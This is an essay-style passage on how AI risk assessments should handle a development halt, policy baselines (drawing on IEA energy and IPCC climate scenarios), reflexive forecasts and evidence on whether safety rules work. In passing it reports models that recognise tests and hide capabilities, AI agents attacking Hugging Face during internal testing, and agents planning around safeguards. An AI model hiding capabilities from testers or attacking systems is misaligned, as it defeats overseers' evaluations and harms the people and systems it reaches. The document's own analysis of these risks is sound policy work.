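The benefits lost through restraint depend on what stops and for how long. People could keep using existing systems during a halt to frontier development. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that even if capabilities froze at their 2026 level, AI would transform economies for years as companies and public services adopted it, the way electricity did. A halt would therefore give up only the part of AI's benefit that would have come from better systems.

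The harm from delaying AI's benefits could still be very large. Existing models may be good enough to help a hospital with its records but not to find a cure that stronger models would find. The six-week delay at one company probably does little harm, whereas MIRI's halt could last for decades. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits as a disadvantage of the halt but don't estimate the loss. A fair comparison would report the benefits lost and the safety gained in each additional year, since the most useful research might come early and the later years might add little.

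#### Concentration of power

A body that could shut down any AI project in the world would have a great deal of power. Barnett and Scher admit that governments could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and they rate the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, at least as high under their halt as under continued light regulation. They believe careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce the danger. Whoever controlled a joint laboratory with the sole right to build advanced AI would also control the best systems. OpenAI defends competition partly because it helps prevent such a concentration of power.

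Unrestrained development could also concentrate power. In the CIGI report's Hyperpower scenario, one country or company controls the only superintelligence, and the main danger is global tyranny. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* avoids the outcome of the race ending but still leaves a small committee with enormous influence. Whether restraint makes this problem better or worse depends on who can order a halt, who can overrule them and whether anyone keeps building during it.

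An assessment would therefore need at least two versions of a halt. In one, all governments could stop building AI above a threshold and let inspectors from several countries check that they have. In the other, they could stop private companies but let a joint laboratory continue. Both might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but only the second creates a laboratory that a government could try to capture.

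## Whether a baseline without policy exists

To estimate what a testing law or a halt would change, assessors need to know what would happen without it. They usually start from a "baseline without policy", but people use that phrase for at least four different futures, and the same law can seem to make a large difference or almost none depending on which one is used. Climate and energy researchers have argued about such baselines for decades.

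### Four baselines

A baseline with literally no policy would exclude even existing laws, and nobody could describe such a future coherently. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the best-known energy scenarios. Its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that every country has a core set of laws that decide how its power sector works, how companies may look for fuel, and which taxes and subsidies apply. Without those laws, a modeller would have no energy market to model. AI developers similarly depend on contract and copyright law, planning permission for data centres and rules on chip exports. Assessors can remove one named law from a scenario to see its effect, but they can't remove all of them.

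A frozen-policy baseline keeps the laws in force on a given date and assumes no new ones. The IEA's version is the Current Policies Scenario, which *Global Energy and Climate Model* (IEA, 2025) limits to measures "formally written into existing legislation and regulation".

An announced-policy baseline adds what governments have said they will do, and the IEA has used two versions of it. In its Announced Pledges Scenario, governments meet every national energy and climate target in full and on time. In its Stated Policies Scenario, the agency includes plans that governments are developing, then judges how far they will succeed given the available money, infrastructure and market conditions. The difference between the two scenarios reflects the agency's view of how much of their promises governments will deliver.

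The last kind is the most likely future, including responses that nobody has made yet. If a serious AI accident is likely before 2030, it includes the laws that parliaments would pass afterwards. This is a forecast, and the IEA repeats in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) that none of its scenarios is one.

Current AI assessments don't fit neatly into any of these. Each of the OECD's trajectories allows for policy that helps or hinders AI, and GO-Science leaves out new British policy but invents many policies for other countries. Extending a capability trend doesn't give a baseline without policy either, because the trend comes from years in which governments subsidised chip factories, restricted exports and mostly left developers alone. Anyone who extends it to 2030 assumes that policy will go on affecting AI about as much as it has so far.

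### Three AI measures under each baseline

Three measures show how much the choice matters. The European Union has postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later models. The third is a hypothetical incident-reporting law that a parliament has passed but that is not yet in force.

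| Measure | No policy at all | Policy frozen today | Announced policy carried out | Most likely future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's postponed duties | Absent | Start on the new date if passed laws count; absent if only laws in force count | Start on the new date, with any other changes the EU has announced | Could start as planned, later or in a weaker form |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Absent, if company promises count as policy | Absent under the IEA's rule, which counts only law | Anthropic keeps its promise | Anthropic might drop it, or rivals might copy it |
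| Incident-reporting law, passed but not in force | Absent | Starts on schedule or never, depending on the same rule as the EU duties | Starts on schedule, with the regulator the government has promised | Depends on the budget, the courts and the next election |

The frozen-policy column causes the most trouble because it looks the simplest. Descriptions of the IEA's scenario differ on whether a law has to be in force. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, describes it as including policies that governments have legislated for or brought into force, while Down To Earth's *COP31* describes it as covering only policies implemented by August 2026. The difference may be small for energy, but much AI law is new and takes effect only after a delay, so counting only laws in force could remove most of it from the baseline and make any proposed law look more useful than it is.

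A baseline also depends on its cut-off date. One dated before the EU postponed its high-risk duties would have them start earlier than one dated after, and assessors could honestly call both "current policy".

Company promises need a separate rule from legislation. The IEA can leave them out because energy policy relies mostly on legislation. In AI, much of the present safety effort is voluntary, including the frameworks of the 12 companies that Bengio and colleagues counted, so a baseline without it would describe a world with fewer precautions than the real one. But in February Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause, so it would be too optimistic to assume that every promise lasts until 2030. I would count what companies are already doing, leave out what they have only promised, and test the baseline once without the voluntary measures.

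Assessors also have to decide what freezing a law means as the technology changes. Japan's standards require new cars to use about 4 litres of fuel per 100 km by 2030, down from 5 in 2016. In the Current Policies Scenario, the figure stays at about 4 litres after 2030. In the Stated Policies Scenario, the IEA assumes that Japan keeps tightening the standard, and new cars use about 3 litres by 2050.

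An AI law's effect can change even if its text doesn't. Suppose a law requires tests for every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If the trends that Hobbs and colleagues report continue for four years, the largest training runs will use at least 256 times as much computation as today, so more of them will exceed the threshold. But, as with the thresholds in a pause treaty, more efficient training will let developers build equally capable models below it. Whether the unchanged law has become stricter or weaker depends on which models are dangerous.

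### The climate panel's worlds without climate policy

The IPCC's first set of scenarios, from 1990, included some with climate policy and some without. For the next two sets, in 1992 and 2000, the panel asked for scenarios without additional climate policy.

The 2000 set shows how much that instruction leaves open. According to *Scenarios*, a team of 50 authors produced 40 scenarios, and the IPCC presented six as markers for the rest. The team arranged its storylines along two axes, from regional to global and from economic to environmental. One storyline therefore described a world with global cooperation and concern for the environment but no new measures specifically to limit climate change. Such a world is politically strange but useful for calculation, because it separates the effect of climate policy from that of everything else a greener society would do.

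More than one future is possible without climate policy. A fast-growing world that runs on coal and a slow-growing one that relies on trains can have very different emissions, even if neither has a carbon tax. The later scenario matrix keeps this variety by giving each socioeconomic pathway its own reference case.

#### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Many people nevertheless called RCP8.5, the pathway with the highest of the four original forcing levels, "business as usual". The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters warned against this label in 2020, as did Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie in 2021. According to *Scenarios*, they thought the pathway's assumptions were implausible and out of date, especially those about how much coal the world would burn.

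One defence is that a baseline shouldn't be judged by how likely it is. Scenario experts insist that any of the futures without new policy can serve as a baseline, and that none is more likely than the others. Modellers have long resisted attaching probabilities to scenarios because they don't want people to read them as predictions. A practical defence of a very high emissions pathway is that it lets researchers study severe warming, which could also happen with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

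I find the practical case convincing for a stress test. An engineer testing whether a sea wall will hold needs a bad case, though not necessarily a likely one. Such a case is much less useful for measuring what policy achieves. Suppose a testing law would leave 50 serious AI incidents a year. The law prevents 50 incidents if the baseline is 100, but 450 if the baseline is an extreme 500, even though its results are the same. A minister would need to know which baseline the assessors believe before spending money based on either number.

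Refusing to give probabilities doesn't prevent the confusion either. Readers who get no guidance on likelihood make their own estimates, and the label "business as usual" leads them to expect that scenario. An AI assessment could keep its most extreme capability path but call it a stress test, and measure a policy's benefits against a range of baselines that includes less extreme ones.

### The energy agency's Current Policies Scenario

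The IEA regularly used the Current Policies Scenario in its annual World Energy Outlook through 2019, then dropped it in 2020. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, quote its explanation that it was "difficult to imagine" such a path "prevailing in today's circumstances". This reason is odd because the IEA insists its scenarios aren't forecasts, and a comparison case doesn't have to come true. The IEA later gave the broader reason that energy markets were in turmoil and policy was changing quickly during the pandemic.

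The IEA brought the scenario back in November 2025, saying there was "merit in revisiting" it because the pandemic and the energy crisis had passed. The Deep Dive's *Global Oil Demand May Keep Rising for Decades, Energy Agency Now Says* reports that the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, gave another reason on a press call, which was that governments were taking different directions on energy policy.

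#### The American pressure

The Trump administration had been pressing the IEA for months, and Evans and Nam attribute the scenario's return to that pressure. Some American politicians had threatened to cut the agency's US funding, according to Mint's *IEA Meeting Ends Without Unity as US Pushes to Scrap Net Zero*. Evans and Nam put the American share of the budget at 14%, but the figures in Business Standard's *US gives IEA one-year deadline to drop net zero focus* (2026), about $6 million out of $22 million, imply 27%.

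The agency denied that it had created the scenario under American pressure. Birol said member governments had asked for a more realistic picture of the energy market, according to Reporter.gr's *IEA*, which draws on the Financial Times. Gregory Brew of the consultancy Eurasia Group, quoted in a second Reporter.gr article, also doubted that politics was the cause and pointed to slow US sales of electric cars and rising Asian demand for petrochemicals and jet fuel. Given the timing, I suspect the pressure mattered, but the agency could also have defended the change on its merits.

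#### Different scenarios, different oil demand

In the 2024 outlook, oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios. The 2025 edition brought back the Current Policies Scenario, in which demand kept rising until 2050. World demand in 2024 was about 100 million barrels a day. The table combines figures from Reporter.gr, Khaleej Times, the Institute for Energy Research and Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025).

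| Edition and scenario | Oil demand, in million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 2025, Current Policies | 105 in 2035 and 113 in 2050 |
| 2025, Stated Policies | Peak of 102 around 2030, then decline |
| 2026, Stated Policies | About 103 in 2030 and just over 101 in 2035 |
| 2026, Additional Response Case | 97 in 2035 and 85 in 2050 |

The difference between the first two rows would matter a great deal to an oil company deciding whether to open a new field, but policy accounts for only part of it. In the Current Policies Scenario, the IEA also assumes slower progress in overcoming technical barriers, such as weak grids and a lack of finance. Bousso (2025), in *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump*, objects in particular to the scenario's treatment of electric cars. Their share of sales reaches 90% in China and the European Union by 2035 but stays at around 15% in countries such as the US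 and India, even though the cars are getting cheaper. A reader therefore can't tell from the totals how much of the difference comes from policy and how much from technology.

Evans and Nam list what this scenario also requires of governments: Japan and South Korea don't carry out their latest electricity plans; Brazil, Turkey and India don't introduce carbon trading as planned; and many countries stop tightening efficiency rules. Each of these is a political event. Freezing policy when a bill is halfway through parliament, for example, means assuming that the bill fails.

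#### The argument over what is usual

The two sides of the dispute disagree about what the present course is. The National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), an American think tank, complained that the 2024 outlook had no scenario for the path the world was actually on. NCEA's *the return of realism in global oil forecasts* welcomes the Current Policies Scenario as filling that gap. *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook*, from IISD, a think tank that works on sustainable development, argues that the scenario is not business as usual, because in it governments abandon their plans and clean technology stops gaining ground.

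The IEA agrees with IISD on this point. It argues that where a new technology is already spreading quickly, business as usual would mean that the change continues and sometimes speeds up. I think this is right and applies even more to AI. In 2026, it is normal for AI companies to revise their safety rules and for governments to announce new AI plans every few months. A baseline in which this stops is useful for comparison, but it is a sharp break with current practice.

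Commentators also disagreed about which scenario was the main one. Bousso thought the Current Policies Scenario appeared to be the base case, while IISD called the Stated Policies Scenario the central one. The IEA had presented the Current Policies Scenario first in both the chapters and the data tables, and readers can easily take the first scenario in a report for the expected one.

#### The 2026 outlook

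In February 2026, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, praised Birol for restoring the scenario but gave the agency about a year to move away from net zero or lose the US as a member. Free Malaysia Today's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026) also quotes Sophie Hermans, the Dutch minister who chaired the meeting. She wanted the IEA to give governments "all scenarios", including net zero, so that they could see what their choices would lead to. Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026) reports that Wright repeated the threat in September.

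The outlook of 19 November kept all three main scenarios: current policies, stated policies and net zero. Down To Earth reports warming by 2100 of about 2.9°C under current policies and 2.5°C under stated policies. In the net-zero scenario, which works backwards from a limit of 1.5°C, warming peaks at about 1.7°C and then falls below the limit.

After war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the agency also added a scenario close to the response scenarios that the second position calls for. This Additional Response Case assumes that governments react by speeding up electrification and using less imported fuel. According to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026), oil demand in 2035 is 4.4 million barrels a day lower in this case than under stated policies.

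The case is a good model for AI because the IEA gives the baseline and the size of the difference. But its baselines also include an assumption about the war. In both the current-policies and stated-policies scenarios, ships pass freely through the strait again by the end of 2027, according to *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense*, a critical summary by the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group. Readers need to know whether the response case keeps that assumption. If the disruption lasts longer in that case, part of the 4.4 million barrels comes from the disruption itself.

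### Warnings that change the outcome

Publishing even a perfect forecast of the most likely future could make it false, because governments would read its warnings and might act on them. Social scientists call this reflexivity: a statement about the future changes the future by changing what people do.

In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year. If companies tighten their security because of the warning and no such attack happens by September 2027, sceptics will say he was wrong, and he can say the warning worked. No one will be able to tell from the outcome alone who is right.

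A hypothetical example shows how publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40% if nobody responds, and a response would cut that risk by three-quarters. Suppose also that higher published estimates make governments more likely to respond, so that the chance of a response is twice the published risk. If assessors publish 40%, the chance of a response is 80% and the real risk falls to 16%, far below the published figure. If they publish 16% instead, the chance of a response is only 32% and the real risk is about 30%, nearly double the published figure.

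Only one published figure would still be accurate after governments reacted to it. If the assessors publish a risk of 25%, the chance of a response is 50%, and the resulting risk is 25%. To find that figure, they would have to know how governments react to their reports, which is much harder to measure than a time horizon. A panel that lowered its figure from 40% to 25% for this reason would have to explain that it was assuming governments would believe its report.

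If a conditional estimate such as "the risk is 40% if nobody responds" is correct when published, it remains correct whatever governments do after reading it. This is the best reason to keep a frozen-policy baseline even when nobody expects policy to stay frozen. But once governments respond, nobody can check the 40% directly, and a body that had exaggerated the risk could always claim that its warning averted the disaster. Assessors can reduce this problem by including checkable intermediate claims, such as how often current models bypass a particular safeguard.

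Projections can also help bring about the outcomes they describe. Some Republicans complained that the IEA had discouraged investment in fossil fuels by predicting early peaks in demand. Grant Hauber of IEEFA, an energy research institute, worried instead that the Current Policies Scenario could raise false hopes for liquefied natural gas and encourage a boom in American export terminals. Both complaints assume that investors act on scenarios, even ones explicitly labelled as not forecasts. A projection of rapid progress in AI capabilities could likewise help bring that progress about if investors treated it as a promise and paid for the necessary data centres.

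Reassuring scenarios may discourage action. Some climate pathways rely heavily on future carbon removal, and critics believe these pathways help sustain the gap between governments' ambitions and their actions by preserving the hope that gradual emissions cuts will be enough. Similarly, an AI baseline that assumed good safety methods would arrive on time could weaken the effort to develop them.

### What assessors have to state

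No baseline is completely free of policy, but one can still be usable if the report states what it includes. For its 2027 report, the UN panel could include in its baseline every law adopted by a given day, even if it is not yet in force, and assume that each law takes effect on the date it now sets. The baseline would include safety measures that companies already apply, but not those they have only promised. It would also assume that thresholds stay at their current levels and that laws due to expire continue unchanged. The panel would also have to state its assumptions about chip supply and research progress.

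That takes one paragraph, and it would let a ministry check whether the baseline already includes its law. The panel should also say whether it thinks this future is likely. It may be for the next year or two, but probably not as far ahead as 2030.

A yearly report needs one more step, because the frozen policies change with each edition. Suppose the 2027 edition's baseline has 100 serious incidents in 2030, and the 2028 edition's has 80. The fall could come from new laws or from a revised view of the technology. To find out, the panel can rerun the projection with the 2027 laws and the 2028 technical assumptions. If that gives 110 incidents, the revised view of the technology raised the projection by 10, and the new laws lowered it by 30.

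## Whether the effects of safety and governance can be estimated

A scenario that includes safety and governance responses needs some estimate of what they achieve, but there is little evidence to base it on. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from company codes to binding laws, and called the evidence of their real-world effectiveness "thin". Some of these instruments have no way of measuring results, and for others only inputs are measured.

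The panel plans a brief on how to evaluate these instruments. Its first brief, in September, was about AI agents and loss of control, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

### Why climate modellers have an easier job

Climate modellers estimate a policy's effect in two steps. They first estimate how far it will cut emissions, which depends on how people and companies behave and is quite uncertain. They then use physics to work out how the cut affects temperature. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the rate at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. A policy that avoids 100 billion tonnes therefore avoids about 0.045°C of warming, whichever country adopts it.

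AI has no measure comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, which warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. The same model may be harmless in one company's hands and dangerous in another's. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a preprint, criticises AI regulation for assuming that harm responds linearly to rules, as if regulators were correcting a stable object from outside. The preprint offers an argument but no measurements. As a hypothetical example, a testing law might persuade a developer to keep its best model for internal use, where the law doesn't apply, which would move the risk instead of reducing it.

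Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to greenhouse gas emissions. Governments can count chips and cap training runs, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so assessors can roughly estimate how much a cap would slow AI down. They can't estimate from this how much harm the cap would prevent, partly because efficiency gains keep changing what a given amount of computation can achieve, and partly because models can change so much after the main training run. The United Nations panel cites research in which tuning made a model up to 51% more persuasive and better prompting added another 27%. After such tuning, small, freely available models could match the leading ones at persuasion, and a cap on large training runs would not cover them.

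Because there is no single linking quantity, assessors have to spell out the causal chain for each measure. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) lists what that involves: how the harm arises, where a rule can interrupt it, how the effect varies from place to place, and what evidence would distinguish one explanation from another. For a testing law, the harm might arise because a developer releases a model without knowing what it can do. The law interrupts this just before release, and it probably works better for dangers that testers already know how to look for. The useful evidence would be the number of serious faults that the developer's own tests missed but independent testers found.

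### What tests of safeguards measure

The most direct evidence comes from tests of single safeguards, because researchers can compare results with and without them. Even then, it can be hard to tell what caused a difference. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined AI assistants for biology, where the same knowledge can help a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. A company that builds such an assistant on another developer's model can add its own safeguard. Two of the set-ups, both using Opus models, appeared to distinguish between risky and harmless requests, but this was due to the model's provider. The added safeguard lowered the score by 4.3 points in one set-up and did not change it in the other.

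Anyone who tested only the finished assistant would have credited the wrong safeguard. This is a small example of the baseline problem, since the provider's protections were already in place. The paper also does not claim to have shown a reduction in biological risk. A refused request cannot be counted as a prevented attack, because the person asking may have had no serious plan or may look elsewhere.

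Developers usually combine several safeguards, and the combined effect depends on whether they fail independently. If four layers each stopped 90% of failures independently, one failure in 10,000 would get through. If all four had the same weakness, it could be one in ten. The July attack on Hugging Face is a reason for scenario writers not to assume independence. Common Dreams reports that the UN panel found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response in that one incident.

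A good measurement can also go out of date. The UN panel, quoted in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents "can understand them and plan around them". An assessor who uses a measured effect in a scenario for 2030 should therefore state when and on which model it was measured, and assume the effect will be somewhat weaker by then.

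### Whether companies do what they promised

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the eight commitments that the White House first secured in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders probe its models for dangerous behaviour. They used only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

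The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, so the scores don't show that AI companies do about half of what they promise. Nor does a high score show that a promise had any effect, because the company might have done the same without it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, and they may have been more careful to begin with. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose whether a commitment changed what they did, which is the information needed for a response scenario.

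There is even less evidence about the effects of laws. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, so nobody can yet measure how many companies comply with them. Companies' scores for keeping promises that carry no penalty are a poor guide to whether they would obey a law with fines.

### Asking experts

Where measurements are missing, assessors can ask specialists what they expect under stated conditions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of skill in biology. According to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the study also found that measures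 including the screening of synthetic DNA and safeguards on AI could bring the risk almost back to its original level.

This is very close to a response scenario because it has a baseline, a rise in capability, a response and an estimate for each. However, the estimates are hard to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would do little to show which estimate is right.

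Researchers can check single steps in the chain, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a follow-up based on a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. After respondents saw the same trial results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the wider risk became much closer. They could all still be wrong, since the trial measured laboratory skill in mid-2025, not epidemics.

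The largest recent survey covers many more risks in less detail. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers, a method called a Delphi study. For each of 24 risks, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) by 2030 in two futures. In "business as usual", governments and companies continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

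| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

It would be a mistake to copy the last column into a scenario as "the effect of regulation". Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert may have answered 12% assuming a licensing law, while another gave the same answer assuming a few voluntary audits. The survey didn't ask which measures would work. The respondents were specialists in AI risk, who have no record as forecasters and may be more worried than other experts. The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size, since expected severity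 fell for all 24 risks.

A panel could repeat the exercise with a named rule instead of a vague effort, and break the question into parts so that readers can see where experts disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much work this takes. It split each type of attack into factors and asked nine cybersecurity experts, a small convenience sample, for a best guess and a plausible range at several levels of AI capability. One model, of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, needed 50 estimates from each expert. To save time, the researchers skipped any factor that already had a probability of at least 85%. Two rounds of estimates can take weeks or months, and AI's time horizon on software tasks could double in that time at the fastest rate the UN panel cites.

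### Simulations and exercises

Computers can try out far more policies than a panel of experts can. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) looked at three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 actions, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI, and these can be combined in about two billion ways.

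The simulation started from short stories, about 340 words on average, that depicted each harm in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrote each story as if a set of actions were in force. A model then scored the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates over many generations, then searched for sets of actions that scored well on harm, cost and public support.

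When harm, cost and support counted equally, the search usually selected one action, and the severity score fell by 1.28 points. When only harm counted, it selected 11 actions on average, and the score fell by 1.76. The first action may provide most of the benefit, or the language model may write a less severe story whenever its input mentions a new policy. The simulation can't distinguish these explanations because it uses no data on real harm.

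Barnett and colleagues validated one part of their method by comparing the model's scores with ratings from 109 people in the US. The correlation was 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, so the model can predict roughly how bad a story will seem to American readers. They did not test whether the actions would reduce harm, and they make this clear by calling their measure "perceived harm mitigation". The four authors rated the costs themselves, and no policymaker has tried the method. In runs that ignored cost, two-thirds of the results included at least one action that the authors considered legally or technically unworkable.

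The method would be more useful earlier, when assessors must choose a few response packages out of thousands. A quick search could find combinations nobody had thought of, and experts could then estimate the effects of the best ones.

In policy exercises, such as CIGI's 2025 workshop with Canadian officials, officials work through a decision together. These exercises can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the legal power to stop a release. But each exercise is one conversation among people from a limited circle, and a second group might decide differently. It also can't show how many incidents a rule would prevent.

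### A testing rule in three parts

Suppose an assessment includes a rule that independent laboratories must test every leading model before release, and that the developer must fix any serious danger the laboratories find. The rule's effect depends on adoption, compliance, and how well the tests work when everybody follows the rule.

Adoption depends on which countries sign up. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed mandatory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations. But the United Nations panel notes that companies in the US and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If neither country joined, the rule might still affect some of those models by restricting access to the markets of countries that did.

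Compliance depends on whether developers submit the right model on time and give testers enough access. The White House scores give some idea of how much companies differ, but not of what they would do if they could be fined.

The effect of the tests is the hardest part to estimate. Models that recognise a test may hide what they can do. The rule also applies only at release, which is too late for some harms. It would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during internal testing, when one of the models involved had not been released.

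The ranges below are invented, to show how the three uncertainties combine.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption: share of leading models the rule covers | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Compliance: share of those that developers submit properly | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Effect: share of dangerous releases that the tests then stop | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Dangerous releases prevented overall | 4% | 17% | 49% |

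The overall result varies twelvefold, and printing only "17%" would hide that. The table also indicates that research on the tests themselves would help most, since their range is the widest in relative terms, with the high figure three times the low one.

A response scenario doesn't need a probability of adoption. The assessors can stipulate that every country with a leading developer adopts the rule, and readers can judge how likely that is. The remaining range is 10% to 54%.

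Adoption, compliance and effectiveness may also depend on each other. A strict rule would catch more dangerous releases but put off governments and developers. If it had 40% adoption, 60% compliance and 60% effectiveness, it would prevent about 14% of dangerous releases. A weak rule with 90% adoption, 90% compliance and 20% effectiveness would prevent about 16%. A scenario that combined the strict rule's effectiveness with the weak rule's adoption and compliance would greatly overestimate how many releases were prevented.

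#### Putting it into words

A scenario can present all this without a single percentage if it keeps the parts separate and gives a confidence level for each finding. The IPCC already rates its confidence in findings this way. For the testing rule, the text might read as follows.

| Part | Wording in the scenario | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The US, China and the EU bring the rule into force in 2028 | Assumed, with no claim about likelihood |
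| Compliance | Most leading developers submit their models, some of them late or with limited access | Low confidence, by analogy with voluntary commitments |
| Effect if followed | Tests stop some dangerous releases, mainly those involving known dangers | Medium confidence in the direction, low in the size |
| Outside the rule | Harm during development continues as before | High confidence, unless other rules change |

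Words can also be falsely precise, or too vague to dispute. The assessors should define "some", for example as between a tenth and a half. They should also say what would make the rule fail, such as models coming to recognise most tests.

A ministry could then work backwards from the effect it needs. If it would accept the rule's costs in return for 10% fewer dangerous releases, and expected only half the models to be submitted properly, the tests would have to stop one in five of the dangerous models submitted. Its technical advisers may find it easier to judge whether the tests can do that than to estimate the effect of the whole rule.

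### The comparison with capability trajectories

Assessors publish capability trajectories even though these are deeply uncertain too. Supporters of response scenarios can fairly ask why a rough estimate of a testing rule's effects should have to meet a higher standard.

Uncertainty alone shouldn't keep estimates of safety and governance effects out of an assessment's scenarios. But errors in these estimates take longer to notice than errors in forecasts of AI capabilities. METR's measurements had already overtaken the OECD's slowest path for AI progress by the month the OECD published it. If an assessment claimed that a testing rule would prevent a third of dangerous releases, no measurement could refute the claim directly, because nobody can observe the same year without the rule. The claim could survive for a decade on the assessment's reputation, and both the rule's supporters and its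 opponents would have reasons to defend a number that suited them.

Assessors can shorten that delay by publishing each part of the estimate separately. Officials can count how many developers submit their models for testing. Laboratories can plant known faults in a model and measure how many the tests detect. If some countries adopt a testing rule before others, researchers can compare them, though models cross borders, so a country without the rule may benefit from its neighbour's tests.

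Anyone who plans from a trajectory that leaves out safety and governance responses is in practice estimating their effect as zero. But the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected some reduction in every risk. For a testing rule, a reduction of uncertain size is better supported than no effect.

The effects of an international halt are harder to estimate. Assessors could roughly calculate its effect on capability, but there is no record of compliance to draw on and no trial showing what safety researchers would achieve in the time gained. A scenario can set out the conditions under which a halt would reduce harm, but any figure for the size of the reduction would, for now, be a guess.

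## What inclusion and exclusion do to an assessment's credibility

Assessors risk their reputation if they publish a rough guess about a testing rule or a halt, but they also risk it if they leave out a scenario that then happens. Which mistake does more damage depends on whose trust they lose, because the public, researchers and governments object to different things.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he only reported a finding, and in others he called for action or backed a particular policy. Readers found him about equally credible in every version except the one where he recommended building more nuclear power plants. The choice of policy seems to have affected his credibility more than the fact that he backed one.

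In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues showed a representative sample of Americans a prediction of sea-level rise. Adding both a best and a worst case raised participants' trust in the scientists, while adding only the worst case did not. The gain disappeared when participants also read that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. This is awkward for AI assessors, who would have to make a similar admission about loss of control.

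Neither experiment used an official assessment or tested ministers or diplomats. The evidence on those readers comes from a few disputes in climate research and the opinions of people who took part in them.

### Carbon removal in climate pathways

Climate pathways came to rely on carbon removal through a series of reasonable steps. Policymakers favoured the lowest forcing level because it fitted the 2°C goal, though according to *Scenarios*, researchers approved it only after a scientific check. Modelling teams then looked for the cheapest way to reach it, using models that discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $200 in 50 years counts as about $17 today. A model will select that over cutting a tonne of emissions now for $50, provided it assumes that the removal technology will work.

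In *Betting on negative emissions* (2014), Sabine Fuss and colleagues counted 116 scenarios consistent with the 2°C goal. In 101 of them, the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits at some point after 2050.

In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called relying on future carbon removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble". A slow start on cutting emissions does little damage if removal works as modelled, but if it fails, governments will have wasted years in which they could have made cuts, and the people who emitted least will suffer most. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued that the IPCC's pathways had helped to make an untried technology politically acceptable, so the panel was shaping policy while claiming only to map the options.

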